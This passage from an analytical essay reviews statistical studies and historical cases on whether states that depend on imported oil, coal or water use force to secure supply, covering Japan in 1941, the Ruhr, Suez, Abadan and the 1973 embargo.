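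The result also depends on how Bareis defines the attacker. It holds when the attacker is the state that took the first military step. When the attacker is instead the state that wanted to change the status quo, the number of suppliers is no longer a significant predictor among politically relevant pairs, although the path to other exporters then is.

If dependent states fight to obtain oil, they should tend to target states that have it. The thesis tests whether dependence makes a state more likely to start a dispute when the other state has oil. In most versions of the test, the target's oil makes no significant difference, and in one dataset dependent states are less likely to start disputes with oil-rich targets. The expected pattern appears in some datasets when Bareis measures the target's oil relative to its national income or military capability. Dependent states may be drawn to poorly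 defended oil, but the evidence is mixed, and it does not show that the target had been selling oil to the attacker or that the dispute was about oil.

### Oil near a border

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, predict that oil near a border tempts an attacker more than oil deep inside a country, because an army that advances far has longer supply lines and gives the defender more chances to stop it. They test this on pairs of countries that have shared a border or had coasts close to each other since the Second World War, measuring the distance from each country's nearest oil field to the border or to the other country's coast.

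Their working paper, *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (2013), reports that when only one country in a pair has oil, and the oil is very near the border, conflict is three to four times as likely as in a pair with no oil. If the oil is very far from the border, conflict is not significantly more likely. The simple correlation between distance and the share of years a pair spent in conflict is −0.11, so distance on its own accounts for about 1% of the variation.

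In a model by Caselli and colleagues, oil can make war more likely even though the country that owns it has more to lose. War in the model redraws the border at random, and either side may have other reasons to want or avoid it. Most of the time, both strongly prefer peace. Suppose each country's net benefit from war follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a country attacks when its benefit is above zero. Each then has a 2.3% probability of attacking. If one country's oil raises its neighbour's benefit by 0.5 and lowers its own by the same amount, the neighbour's probability rises to 6.7% and the owner's falls to 0.6%. The total risk rises because the owner was already unlikely to attack, so its extra caution removes little risk.

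The result holds when Caselli and colleagues use only pairs in which oil was discovered after the border was set, and when they use only winding borders, which probably follow rivers or mountains. This suggests that the result does not arise because oil influenced where the border was drawn. They also control for lasting differences between countries, so a few unusually aggressive states cannot easily explain it. But Bareis notes that a 2015 study by Schultz, which located the conflicts more precisely, found significant effects in the opposite direction. The threefold to fourfold increase is therefore less certain than the paper's own checks suggest.

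Even if the estimate is right, it measures opportunity more than need. In the model, countries value oil fields for their monetary value, and there is no trade, consumption or supply cut-offs. The comparison does not distinguish a neighbour without oil that is desperate for fuel from one that can buy all it wants from distant sellers, or one that wants the field only for the revenue. This is clearer in the results for pairs where both countries produce oil, such as Iraq and Kuwait in 1990. In those pairs, conflict becomes much more likely as the two countries' fields lie at more unequal distances from the border.

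Caselli and colleagues also found that oil-rich countries were less likely to start conflicts, and less likely still if their own oil lay close to the border. This fits the claim about dependence, because neighbours without oil may have done more of the attacking, and many of them would have been importers. Testing that link would require adding each neighbour's imports and suppliers to the data on distance. Bareis compared the two motives in the thesis and found that scarcity at home predicted disputes more strongly than oil abroad did.

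### Exporters as targets and attackers

In *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, de Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) argue that powerful importers make oil exporters less likely to be attacked. War interrupts the flow of oil, and a conqueror that gains control of more reserves can charge higher prices. Importers therefore have reason to defend exporters, much as the protector does in the model of Battiston and colleagues. The importer does not take the oil itself, they argue, because occupation is expensive, and in their model the cost of governing a territory rises with its oil wealth. For the values they plot, the more oil an importer buys from its supplier, the less willing it is to conquer that supplier.

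They test this on pairs of states from 1946 to 1999, with about 805,000 observations in the fuller models. They count a state as an oil exporter if oil provides at least a third of its export revenue. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the same odds as in a pair where neither state exports oil. Because these events are rare, the ratio is almost the same as the relative risk.

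| Type of dispute | Only the target exports oil (95% interval) | Only the initiator exports oil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any militarized dispute | 1.10 (0.78–1.54) | 1.48 (1.14–1.92) |
| Dispute with at least one battle death | 0.71 (0.44–1.15) | 0.79 (0.52–1.18) |
| War | 0.23 (0.10–0.52) | 0.72 (0.45–1.16) |

The left-hand column is closer to the claim about dependence because it pairs oil exporters with states that do not export oil. The non-exporters were about as likely to start disputes with exporters as with other states, and much less likely to start wars with them. But the interval for all disputes is wide, ranging from exporters being attacked 20% less often than other states to 50% more often, so the study does not rule out a moderate effect of oil on low-level disputes.

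The reduction in wars is also fragile. It comes from a model that treats pairs of exporters separately, and without that distinction the ratio for targets is 0.59 and no longer significant. de Soysa and colleagues write that pairs of exporters are also less likely to fight wars, but the coefficients in their table imply that the odds of war are about 76% higher for these pairs than for pairs without oil. The evidence that exporters are safe from other exporters is therefore weak.

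In separate tests, the United States and other major powers, the importers most able to seize distant oil, were no more likely to use force against oil exporters than against other states, although there were too few wars to analyze on their own. These powers were also less likely to regard exporters as rivals, even though exporters disagreed with them more often in United Nations votes. These findings count against the idea that powerful importers routinely attack their suppliers. They do not show what importers do when supplies are cut off, because the data record whether a state exports oil but not who buys it or whether the sales have stopped.

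Bareis's thesis, which uses a different measure, also supports the idea that customers defend a supplier they rely on. States that sold oil to more customers were generally less likely to become targets. However, peaceful states may also find it easier to win and keep customers, so the protective effect may be smaller than it looks.

In the right-hand column, exporters start more disputes than other states, mostly minor ones. De Soysa and colleagues think that protection makes exporters bolder, because importers tolerate minor aggression as long as the oil keeps flowing. Colgan instead attributes the aggression to exporters with revolutionary governments. Oil income lets their leaders buy weapons and political support, so they face less risk at home if aggression abroad fails. He counts a government as revolutionary if its leader came to power through force or a mass uprising and then transformed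 at least three of seven areas of national life, such as property ownership or the relationship between state and religion.

Colgan's data cover 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. He estimates how many disputes a state with average population, income and other characteristics would start each year. The last column gives the chance of at least one such dispute in a year, 1 − e^(−λ), assuming disputes arrive at a constant rate λ.

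| Type of state | Aggressive disputes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No large oil exports, not revolutionary | 0.11 | 10% |
| Petrostate, not revolutionary | 0.09 | 9% |
| No large oil exports, revolutionary | 0.16 | 15% |
| Petrostate, revolutionary | 0.39 | 32% |

Most petrostates were therefore no more aggressive than comparable states without oil. Revolutionary petrostates were far more aggressive, but even they would start no dispute in about two years out of three. The table gives the chances of a dispute with at least one other state. The chances for a single pair of states are far smaller. De Soysa and colleagues' predictions are all below 0.15% a year for starting a dispute and below 0.015% a year for starting a war.

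The estimate for revolutionary petrostates comes from only 125 country-years, many of them in the Middle East. Colgan dropped important countries such as Iraq and Iran one at a time and found the same pattern, so no single state explains it. His results fit cases such as Libya's wars with Chad and Iraq's invasion of Iran, in which the attacker sold oil.

### Oil wealth and resource income

In *The Hard Power of Natural Resources*, Strüver and Wegenast (2018) come closer to the popular view. Studying pairs of states from 1946 to 2001, they find that countries with large oil reserves are more often the targets of military action, and that large deposits are associated with more intense disputes. Oil production, reserves and exports are also associated with starting disputes, but oil per person has no such association. Their earlier paper on individual states, *Ex oleo bellare*, likewise linked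 total oil production, but not production per person, to starting disputes.

They read the difference as evidence that oil affects conflict through military strength and foreign interests more than through domestic politics. It could also reflect size, because large countries tend to have more oil in total, more neighbours and wider interests to fight over. In a thesis, Bareis reproduced much of their pattern using several sources of oil data, then added fixed effects to control for lasting differences. Most of the links disappeared or changed direction, and on several measures more oil went with a lower risk of being targeted. Exceptions included some measures of oil deposits, particularly on land, which still went with a higher risk. On this evidence, much of the original association came from the kind of countries that have oil, although a link between deposits and attack may remain.

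Strüver and Wegenast also find that "oil dependence" raises the risk of conflict. They list it with production, reserves and exports, so it most likely means that a country's economy depends on oil income. But the same term can describe both Kuwait, which lives from selling oil, and Japan, which has to buy it.

al Shami, Arayssi and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Resource Dependence and War Nexus*, use the word in Kuwait's sense. They measure natural resource rents, roughly the value of what a country extracts minus the cost of extracting it, for all countries and territories from 1960 to 2022. Higher rents go with a higher probability of war, and greater openness to trade goes with a lower one. But they count all types of war, and the link with rents is most prominent in civil wars. A rebel group that fights for control of a mine at home is not a foreign customer that fears a cut-off. Their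 study has the longest coverage of those discussed here, but it provides almost no evidence about importers.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between owning a resource and having access to it. Japan had almost no oil of its own in 1941 and has almost none today, so a study of endowments would treat the two cases alike, even though Japan's access to foreign oil has changed completely. Bareis improves on this by measuring access through the network of suppliers, but the network reflects last year's trade, so a government that has just received a credible embargo threat may still have twenty suppliers in the data. Stocks, the time needed to replace a supplier, and Copeland's trade expectations remain largely unmeasured.

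The studies also count different things. Some count any involvement in a dispute, which includes being attacked, so we cannot infer who wanted the oil from a finding that oil states are involved more often. Recording who started the dispute is better but can still mislead. An embargo imposed by law does not count as a use of force, so a customer that responds with warships is recorded as the initiator. If the supplier had used its navy to enforce the cut-off, the supplier would be recorded as the initiator instead, even though the customer's loss would be the same.

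Most disputes in these data are also far less serious than a seizure. This matters because de Soysa and colleagues find that exporters start more disputes overall but not more deadly ones. Bareis finds a larger effect for wars than for lesser disputes, which would make the result more relevant to seizure, but few pairs of states fought wars between 1962 and 2010, so that estimate depends on few cases. Even a war between a customer and its supplier may have nothing to do with the supply, so historical work such as Emily Meierding's review of oil disputes is needed alongside the statistics.

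Reverse causation is a particular problem for studies of trade. An aggressive state may lose suppliers before it starts a dispute, because sellers impose sanctions or expect trouble. The data would then show it losing suppliers just before it attacked, even if the loss had no influence on its decision. Using trade from the previous year, as Bareis does, rules out the simplest version of this problem but does not help when tension builds over several years, as it did between Japan and the United States before 1941. A better test would use cut-offs unrelated to the importer's behaviour, such as those caused by a civil war or natural disaster in the supplier's country.

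Almost all of this evidence concerns oil. Bareis reports that Reuveny and Barbieri tested a range of natural resources in 2014 and found significant effects on conflict between states, but describes studies of this kind as only a tentative test of scarcity. In first results from Bareis's own thesis, states that depended on foreign natural gas or minerals were more likely to start disputes, but dependence on coal had no effect and the results for wood were inconsistent. The mineral category combines gold, tin and iron, so it cannot show whether states fight over minerals they urgently need or those that are merely valuable. Colgan found no evidence that other minerals have the same effect as oil on revolutionary governments, but had only seven country-years to test this.

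Research on newer materials has so far covered only the countries that sell them. *The effects of renewable essential materials on arms transfers and militarised interstate disputes*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Strathclyde, argues that exports of the materials needed for renewable energy give leaders money to buy weapons. This argument is similar to Colgan's account of oil and has little bearing on countries that need the materials. None of the studies described here measures dependence on foreign electricity or chips. Findings about oil may also not apply to chips, because a captured oil field is much easier to keep running than a captured chip factory.

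## Historical cases in which a dependent state used force

The political scientist Emily Meierding examined nearly a century of conflicts over oil territory, case by case, to find out what the attackers wanted.

### A century of conflicts over oil territory

In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding (2020) looks for "classic oil wars", severe conflicts that states start mainly to obtain oil. According to Karam and colleagues, she reviewed about 600 militarized interstate disputes from 1912 to 2010 and found about 180 in territory that had oil or gas, or was believed at the time to have it. She determined what each of the 180 was about and sorted them into four groups.

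*The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (Meierding, 2020) sorts conflicts on oil territory into four groups. More than 85% were "red herrings", in which states fought for some other reason, such as national pride or regional dominance. Fewer than twenty were "oil spats", small clashes that states did begin over oil. Meierding describes these as brief and mostly without deaths. Greece and Turkey have had them, as have China and Vietnam, and none has grown into a larger armed conflict. A handful were "oil campaigns", attacks made for oil during a war that had begun over something else, such as Britain's seizure of Mosul at the end of the First World War, Germany's drive into the Caucasus and Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies. The only "oil gambit", a severe attack that seizes oil for a wider political purpose, was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

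No state has started a war mainly to take oil, unless Iraq's invasion of Kuwait counts. The price of oil made no visible difference. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book, notes that states avoided such wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145.

Meierding could not rely on what people said at the time, because an accusation of fighting for oil is useful propaganda. A researcher who believed such accusations would find far more oil wars than there were. During the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, both Bolivia and Paraguay blamed oil interests, as did Bolivia's opposition and the American senator Huey Long, who wanted to attack Standard Oil. Many of them knew that the story was false.

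Her search would have found almost any war begun to capture oil fields, since such a war has to reach territory with oil. It is less suited to finding wars over oil routes, which *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* treats as a separate path from oil to conflict. It also doesn't distinguish attackers that needed oil from those that didn't. Venezuela, for example, has quarreled with Guyana but has enormous oil reserves of its own. Because the review starts from disputes, it cannot show how often dependent states attack.

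Meierding attributes the scarcity of oil wars to four deterrents. An invasion may wreck the wells, pipelines and refineries that the attacker wants. Occupation is expensive because oil takes years to extract, and the local population may resist the whole time. Other states may retaliate with censure, sanctions or force. Conquest also frightens off foreign oil companies, whose money and skills many states need to keep a field producing. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* adds that these deterrents were already strong when oil first became worth fighting over, around 1912. Nationalism had by then made foreign rule harder to impose, and norms against conquest were emerging. Earlier conquests for gold, spices and salt had faced less nationalism and weaker norms.

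In the threshold formula, damage and missing investment lower s, the share of output that survives capture, while occupation and retaliation raise C, the cost of attack. But these obstacles matter much less to a state that is already at war. It has mobilised its army, its enemies can hardly punish it further, and foreign companies have mostly left. Its enemies may also be blocking its imports, which pushes r, the chance of continued trade, towards zero. Under the formula, we would therefore expect states to seize oil during existing wars and rarely otherwise, and Meierding's classification fits that pattern.

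Meierding's reviewers think she sorts conflicts too strictly. Emma Ashford objects that the categories exclude oil wars by definition, because "spats" don't count if too few people died and "campaigns" don't count if a larger war was already under way. Ashford would instead say that oil grabs are exceptionally rare. Jeff Colgan agrees that people overstate states' willingness to fight for oil, but he doesn't accept that oil wars are a myth. He argues that all wars have several causes, and that Meierding's own definition of a classic oil war seems to fit both Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and Japan's attack in 1941, which brought new states into the war and greatly enlarged it.

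Meierding replies that her question is why wars start. If oil only inspires campaigns within wars that have other origins, a government that wants to prevent wars should attend to those origins. She doesn't deny that oil can contribute to conflict, and she allows that Kuwait may be an exception. This is a fair defence of her book, but the claim about dependence concerns whether a customer attacks to secure its supply, even during a war that began for other reasons. The oil campaigns therefore count as evidence for the claim, and Ashford's wording is the better summary here.

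Britain's seizure of Mosul is weaker evidence that dependence leads to seizure than it first appears. Kelanic argues that fears of an oil shortage in 1917 and 1918, and of shrinking American exports after the war, led British officials to seek control of Mesopotamia. Anand Toprani answers that the shortage was partly artificial. Britain and France had overstated their needs to build up reserves, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had moved tankers to the Far East to win back customers from Shell. The crisis ended when the tankers returned. Britain also feared losing American oil but seized Ottoman land, where drillers made the first major oil strike only in 1927.

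### Japan in 1941

Japan is the best case for the claim that dependence leads to attack. In 1937, the United States met 80% of Japan's growing oil needs (Financial History, 2020). *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994), an American air force officer's study of the campaign against Japanese oil, describes how the Japanese government tried to produce more fuel at home during the 1930s but fell far short. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, said in September 1941 that officials had expected to face these difficulties eventually.

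In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. Japan could still apply for licences to buy some oil, but American officials released no money to pay for it, so sales stopped.

The size of Japan's oil stocks influenced its decision to go to war. At the end of July 1941, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the stocks would last about two years in peace or eighteen months in war. On those figures, each month of peace used up enough oil for about three weeks of fighting. By waiting from August to December, Japan shortened the war it could fight on its own reserves from eighteen months to fifteen. Another year of talks would have reduced that to six months.

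Japan's falling oil stock gave it a reason to attack early. Japan negotiated for only four months, although it had enough oil for eighteen, because its navy might have to fight for the next supply and needed most of the stock for the fighting. A country that needed oil only to run its factories could have kept negotiating until its tanks were nearly empty.

Talks with Washington went on until late November, when the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. On 1 December an imperial conference approved war. According to Wolborsky, Japan planned to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, take the oil of the East Indies, and fortify a ring of Pacific islands. It hoped the United States would then choose not to fight its way across the ocean.

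Japan depended mainly on the United States for oil, and the United States had done the most to cut it off, but Japan seized oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. It could not capture wells in Texas or California, while the East Indies were within reach and Germany had occupied the Netherlands since May 1940. In a table of pairs of states, Japan's dependence would appear mainly in the row for the United States, and its seizure of oil in the row for the Netherlands. A study that tested only whether customers seize their main supplier's assets would miss the connection between the dependence and the seizure.

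Japan held the main oil fields in the Indies by the spring of 1942, but they were not in working order. *East Indies episode* (Fabricius and Doeve, 1949) recounts how the Royal Dutch-Shell group demolished its oil installations. A wartime intelligence estimate reproduced by History Commons put Japan's annual needs from the Indies at about 28 million barrels of black oil and 2 to 3 million barrels of aviation fuel. It estimated that Japan secured only about 11 million barrels of crude there in 1942, but forecast 55 million for 1943. These figures were outsiders' guesses, and the estimate was, by its own account, based on little definite intelligence. If they were roughly right, the wells recovered within two years, so the damage from the invasion was severe but temporary.

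The lasting problem was transport. The table compares the deliveries reported in Financial History with the estimated need of about 30 million barrels a year.

| Month | Oil shipped to Japan (barrels) | Yearly rate (barrels) | Share of estimated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | 1,750,000 | 21 million | about 70% |
| October 1944 | 300,000 | 3.6 million | about 12% |
| April 1945 | none | none | 0% |

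The shares are rough, since crude and refined fuel differ, but their direction is clear enough. They also understate what Japan gained, because its navy could take some of its fuel in the south without sending it home first. In late 1943 the US Navy made tankers the top target of its submarines, and Japan could not protect its tankers or replace those it lost.

Wolborsky explains that one tanker could carry fuel oil straight from the Indies to the naval base at Singapore until air raids put the refineries in the Indies out of action. After that, three tankers had to take crude to Japan and a fourth had to bring the refined fuel back south, and each voyage gave the submarines another chance to attack. By the time American bombers attacked the refineries in Japan in May 1945, those refineries had almost no crude left to process.

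Unlike the conqueror in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, Japan could still lose its captured supply to a blockade. The oil wells were several thousand kilometres from its factories, across a sea it soon lost control of. In the threshold formula, s should therefore measure what reaches the customer. Measured this way, s fell from around 0.7 in the summer of 1943 to zero less than two years later.

### Whether the war in China was the real cause

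Toprani writes that historians of Imperial Japan would now call Pearl Harbor a desperate attempt to keep what Japan had taken in China since 1931, and that none would call it the opening of an oil war. Meierding likewise treats the attack as a continuation of the war with China that began in 1937. On this reading, oil at most decided when Japan would strike. *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (Walker 2024) presents the Pacific war as a resource war that Japan fought to gain energy independence, so historians agree less than Toprani suggests.

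Direct testimony supports the oil explanation. When American interrogators asked Vice Admiral Hoshina, who had headed the Naval Affairs Bureau, why Japan had gone to war, he answered, "The stoppage of oil imports." I would not put much weight on this, because he was a naval officer speaking after a defeat. The navy burned much of the oil, while the army had started the war in China, so he had good reason to point to the embargo.

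The order of events suggests that Japan attacked because its oil was cut off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States throughout the 1930s without attacking, so dependence alone was not enough. During its first four years of war in China, the oil kept coming and Japan left the Dutch East Indies alone. After the Netherlands fell in 1940, the islands had little protection, but Japan sent trade missions to Batavia, the colonial capital, to ask for more oil. It sent troops only after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. If Japan had intended to invade regardless of the cut-off, we would expect it to have done so in the summer of 1940, when the opportunity was best.

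Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by giving up its conquests in China, an option the threshold formula leaves out. Let G be the value Japan's government placed on what it would have to give up. Conceding restores the full value of supply, V, but loses G, so it is worth V − G. With the earlier numbers, V is 100 and an attack is worth 26, so attacking is better than conceding only if G is above 74. A government that cared little about China would have accepted the American terms, but Japan had fought there for four years and lost a great many lives, and the army that had started the war dominated foreign policy.

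The war in China explains both why the United States cut off Japan's oil and why Japan refused the conditions for restoring it. The cut-off explains why Japan then attacked the East Indies and the United States, and why it felt unable to wait. The need for oil determined Japan's target and widened the war, as well as setting its timing. But Japan lost its supply because of its own conquests, which makes it a poor model for most states that import oil.

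### The Ruhr, the Caucasus and Suez

France depended on German coke to fuel its blast furnaces. It regained Lorraine's iron ore after the First World War but still lacked coking coal, and the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to deliver coal as reparations. In 1922 Germany delivered about 11.7 million tonnes of the 13.8 million due, a shortfall of 15%. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, which a disarmed Germany could not defend.

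When France occupied the Ruhr in 1923, miners and railwaymen refused to work for the occupiers, and the German government paid them to hold out. The Ruhr's coal output fell from about 97 million tonnes in 1922 to about 42 million in 1923. For months the occupiers shipped out only a fraction of what Germany had been delivering, and French ironworks shut down furnaces. Deliveries recovered after Germany gave up its resistance in September and the mine owners agreed to supply reparations coal again. France had used force over a 15% shortfall in deliveries, and the occupation at first made that shortfall much larger. Historians still argue over how much coke mattered to the decision, since France also wanted reparations money and a weaker Germany.

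Germany sought oil in the order that Kelanic's theory predicts. It promoted production at home from 1936, relied on friendly Romania from 1939, and turned to conquest in the Soviet Union in 1941. But the invasion ended deliveries from an existing supplier, which had sold Germany roughly 900,000 tonnes of oil under the pact of August 1939. Oil was one of several aims, and Toprani warns against any account that leaves out Nazi racial ideology.

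According to *World War II*, an undated online overview, Hitler designed the summer offensive of 1942 to take the Caucasian oil fields, and split his forces between the oil and Stalingrad. German troops reached Maikop in August, but the retreating Soviets had wrecked the wells. The field had produced around 50,000 barrels a day before the war. The Germans are usually credited with extracting about 70 a day, a little over 0.1% of that, before they withdrew in January 1943. They never reached Baku, which produced most of the Soviet Union's oil.

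In 1956, Britain and France used force over a supply route, the Suez Canal, which carried about two-thirds of western Europe's oil. Egypt had nationalised the company that ran the canal in July. This put Egypt in a position to stop the traffic, but ships kept moving under Egyptian management through the summer and autumn. Britain and France feared a cut-off but had not experienced one.

Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October 1956, by arrangement with Britain and France, whose troops landed a week later. Egypt sank dozens of ships in the Suez Canal and closed it until the following April. Syrian soldiers blew up pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq, and Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France. Britain rationed petrol from December until May. The United States, which could have made up much of the loss, held back large-scale help until Britain and France agreed to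 leave.

Oil was again only part of the motive. Britain also wanted to bring down Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and France resented his support for the rebels in Algeria. The attack was meant to keep the Suez Canal open to oil shipments, but it led Egypt to block the canal by sinking ships in it, which took very little military strength.

### Iraq's attack on a fellow producer

Iraq had plenty of oil but was short of money when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It owed large debts from its war with Iran, and oil prices had fallen. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were pumping more than the quotas set by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and Kuwait refused to cancel Iraq's debt to it. Iraq complained that each dollar off the price of a barrel cost it about $1 billion a year, which is roughly right for exports of 2.7 million barrels a day.

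A dependent customer wants more oil on the market at a lower price, whereas Iraq wanted less oil at a higher price. Toprani uses this difference to distinguish Iraq's invasion of Kuwait from the German and Japanese campaigns. The test is useful in other cases too, because an attacker that would gain from a smaller world supply is acting as a rival producer, even if it badly wants the oil field.

Meierding goes further and argues that oil was not Iraq's fundamental motive for invading Kuwait. Records captured from Saddam Hussein's government in 2003 show that he believed the United States was trying to overthrow him and had engineered the fall in oil prices to do it. Colgan still counts the invasion as an oil war, and points out that Iraqi troops later entered an oil-rich part of Saudi Arabia. Meierding answers that Khafji, the town they briefly held, was more than forty miles from the nearest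 Saudi oil field, and that Iraq attacked it to draw American troops into a damaging ground battle. Her explanation of the attack is more convincing. But oil and fear of the United States are hard to separate as motives for the invasion, because Saddam thought the United States would destroy him by keeping his oil revenue low.

*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* lists three conditions for another attempt to seize oil like Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The attacker must believe that its survival is at stake and that foreign oil would save it, have a neighbour with oil that it can defeat, and have run out of other ways to get oil or revenue. Iraq met all three and still lost Kuwait within seven months, after sanctions and a war with an American-led coalition.

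### What the cases have in common

In all three oil campaigns, the attacker targeted oil held by someone other than the state that had cut off its imports or might do so. Britain feared losing American exports and took Ottoman land. Japan, cut off by the United States, seized Dutch oil fields. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while the British navy blocked German imports from overseas. Each victim had oil within the attacker's reach. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* similarly expects that if the United States interrupted China's oil during a war between them, China's most likely targets would be in central Asia or Siberia. A country can therefore be at risk because of a cut-off it had no part in.

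The Ruhr and Suez are the two cases here in which dependent states attacked when they were not already fighting a major war. In both, the attackers were far stronger than the defender, and the supply fell immediately. The table includes only states that used force, so it can't show how often dependent states attack.

| Case | Dependence | Cut-off | Existing war | Reachable target | Yield after capture |
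|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Mosul, 1918 | High, on American oil | Feared | Yes | Ottoman territory | No major strike until 1927 |
| France and Belgium, Ruhr, 1923 | High for coke | Partial, 15% short in 1922 | No | Disarmed Germany | Small for months, then recovered |
| Japan, East Indies, 1941–42 | About 80% of oil from one supplier | Actual | Yes, in China | Colony of an occupied country | About 70% of estimated need in August 1943, none by April 1945 |
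| Germany, Caucasus, 1942 | High | Actual, by blockade and its own invasion | Yes | Maikop, but not Baku | About 0.1% of Maikop's earlier output |
| Britain and France, Suez, 1956 | About two-thirds of western Europe's oil used the canal | Feared | No | Canal zone | Canal closed for about five months |
| Iraq, Kuwait, 1990 (rival producer) | None for oil, high for oil revenue | None, but falling revenue | No | Small neighbour | Lost within seven months |

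## Historical cases in which a dependent state held back

In each case below, a dependent state lost a critical supply or faced a serious threat of losing it. None invaded its supplier, though one helped overthrow the supplier's government.

### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, while Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The United States then imported a little over a third of its oil, and only a minority of those imports came from Arab states. Western Europe and Japan depended far more on Middle Eastern oil.

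James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, warned the British ambassador that it was "no longer obvious to him" that the United States could not use force, according to UPI (2003). Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers, took this seriously enough to write a secret assessment in December. The committee judged that seizing the oil fields was "the possibility uppermost in American thinking", according to the released file quoted in CBS News' *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?* It expected American airborne troops to take installations in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and thought Washington might ask Britain to do the same in Abu Dhabi.

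The committee also calculated that the target countries held more than 28 billion tonnes of oil, or roughly 200 billion barrels, enough for the United States and its allies, according to Al Jazeera's *US ready to invade Middle East in 1973* (2004). But it estimated that the occupation would have to last ten years while the West developed other sources of energy, and that it would bring the "total alienation" of the Arabs and much of the Third World. Frankel reported in *U.S. Mulled Seizing Oil Fields In '73* (2004) that the committee linked the danger of such an occupation to a further deterioration, such as a breakdown of the ceasefire between Israel and the Arab states.

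All of this was a British reading of American intentions. A month later John Hunt, Britain's cabinet secretary, edited a draft to say that the United States had "no intention to use force" rather than "no plans" for it, according to memos published by Middle East Eye. He had seen intelligence reports of American contingency plans, either to use force directly or to depose governments, but he did not assume that Washington would act on them unless diplomacy seemed to be getting nowhere. He also thought Schlesinger's public warnings had been useful.

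Diplomacy made some progress. Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their forces in January 1974, and most Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March. The embargo had also hurt its targets less than a complete cut-off would have, because oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries. As a result, an embargo aimed at two countries caused a shortage and price rise for everyone. In the threshold formula, r (the chance that trade continues) never came close to zero.

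Japan needed the oil more than the United States did, since it imported nearly all its oil, but it could not have sent an army to the Gulf. In November 1973 its government called on Israel to withdraw from occupied territory, and in December the producers reclassified Japan as a friendly country. Japan gave up very little by making this statement, whereas conceding in 1941 would have meant leaving China. The United States was less dependent but had the means to attack, and it was the country that talked of using force.

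### Britain and Abadan

In the spring of 1951, Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held a majority of the shares. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, an official history, calls the enterprise the greatest single British investment overseas. In a Commons debate that June, one speaker put the Iranian fields' output at about 35 million tons and the refinery's at about 25 million (Hansard, 1951).

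British planners prepared an operation called Buccaneer to hold Abadan. During July, troops stood by and loaded weapons and stores onto aircraft several times. Ministers dropped the plan in September, and the last British staff left in early October.

Several of the people involved later explained the decision. *What the Butler Saw* (2022) reports that Rohan Butler, the Foreign Office historian who wrote the official account, cited Britain's inability to project military power after losing India, and American opposition. Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, recalled in a memoir excerpted in The Mossadegh Project's *Herbert Morrison on Iran* that an effective force would have taken a long time to assemble and might have failed. The government kept force in reserve only in case Iranians attacked British nationals. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, said a decade later that force would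 have been strategically and morally wrong (Norouzi, *Clement Attlee*, 2025).

These accounts all date from after Suez, when it was easy to see that not invading had been wise. But Attlee had already told his cabinet in September 1951 that Britain could not risk a break with the United States over Abadan, so ministers did not cite American opposition only in hindsight. It is harder to judge how much a shortage of troops mattered. Cass notes in *A Splutter of Musketry* that Britain had an army of more than 400,000 and the world's second-largest navy. It had enough forces overall but would have struggled to get them to Abadan quickly and keep them there.

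Iran wanted buyers for its oil and never refused to sell to Britain, but the British company threatened to sue anyone who bought from Iran. By 1952, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq had raised their output enough to replace the lost oil. Britain's losses were its property, its profits and the dollars that the oil earned.

In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who had nationalised Iran's oil industry. Under an agreement the following year, the British company received 40% of a new consortium that ran the industry, and American companies another 40%, while Iran remained the formal owner. According to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), historians still disagree about why the United States chose covert action and why it did so in early 1953, and much of Britain's part remains unknown for lack of declassified documents.

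Britain chose not to use its army against Iran in 1951, but it later helped to remove Iran's government covertly and recovered part of what it had lost. The coup should count as an attack on a supplier, so a study that counted only invasions would be misleading if it classed this case as restraint. However, the coup is weak evidence that dependence causes such attacks, because by 1953 Britain was getting its oil elsewhere and the United States had never needed Iran's.

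### Egypt and the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi said in October 2026 that the Nile provides more than 98% of Egypt's renewable water, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers*. The Blue Nile, where Ethiopia has built its dam, carries about 60% of the river's flow.

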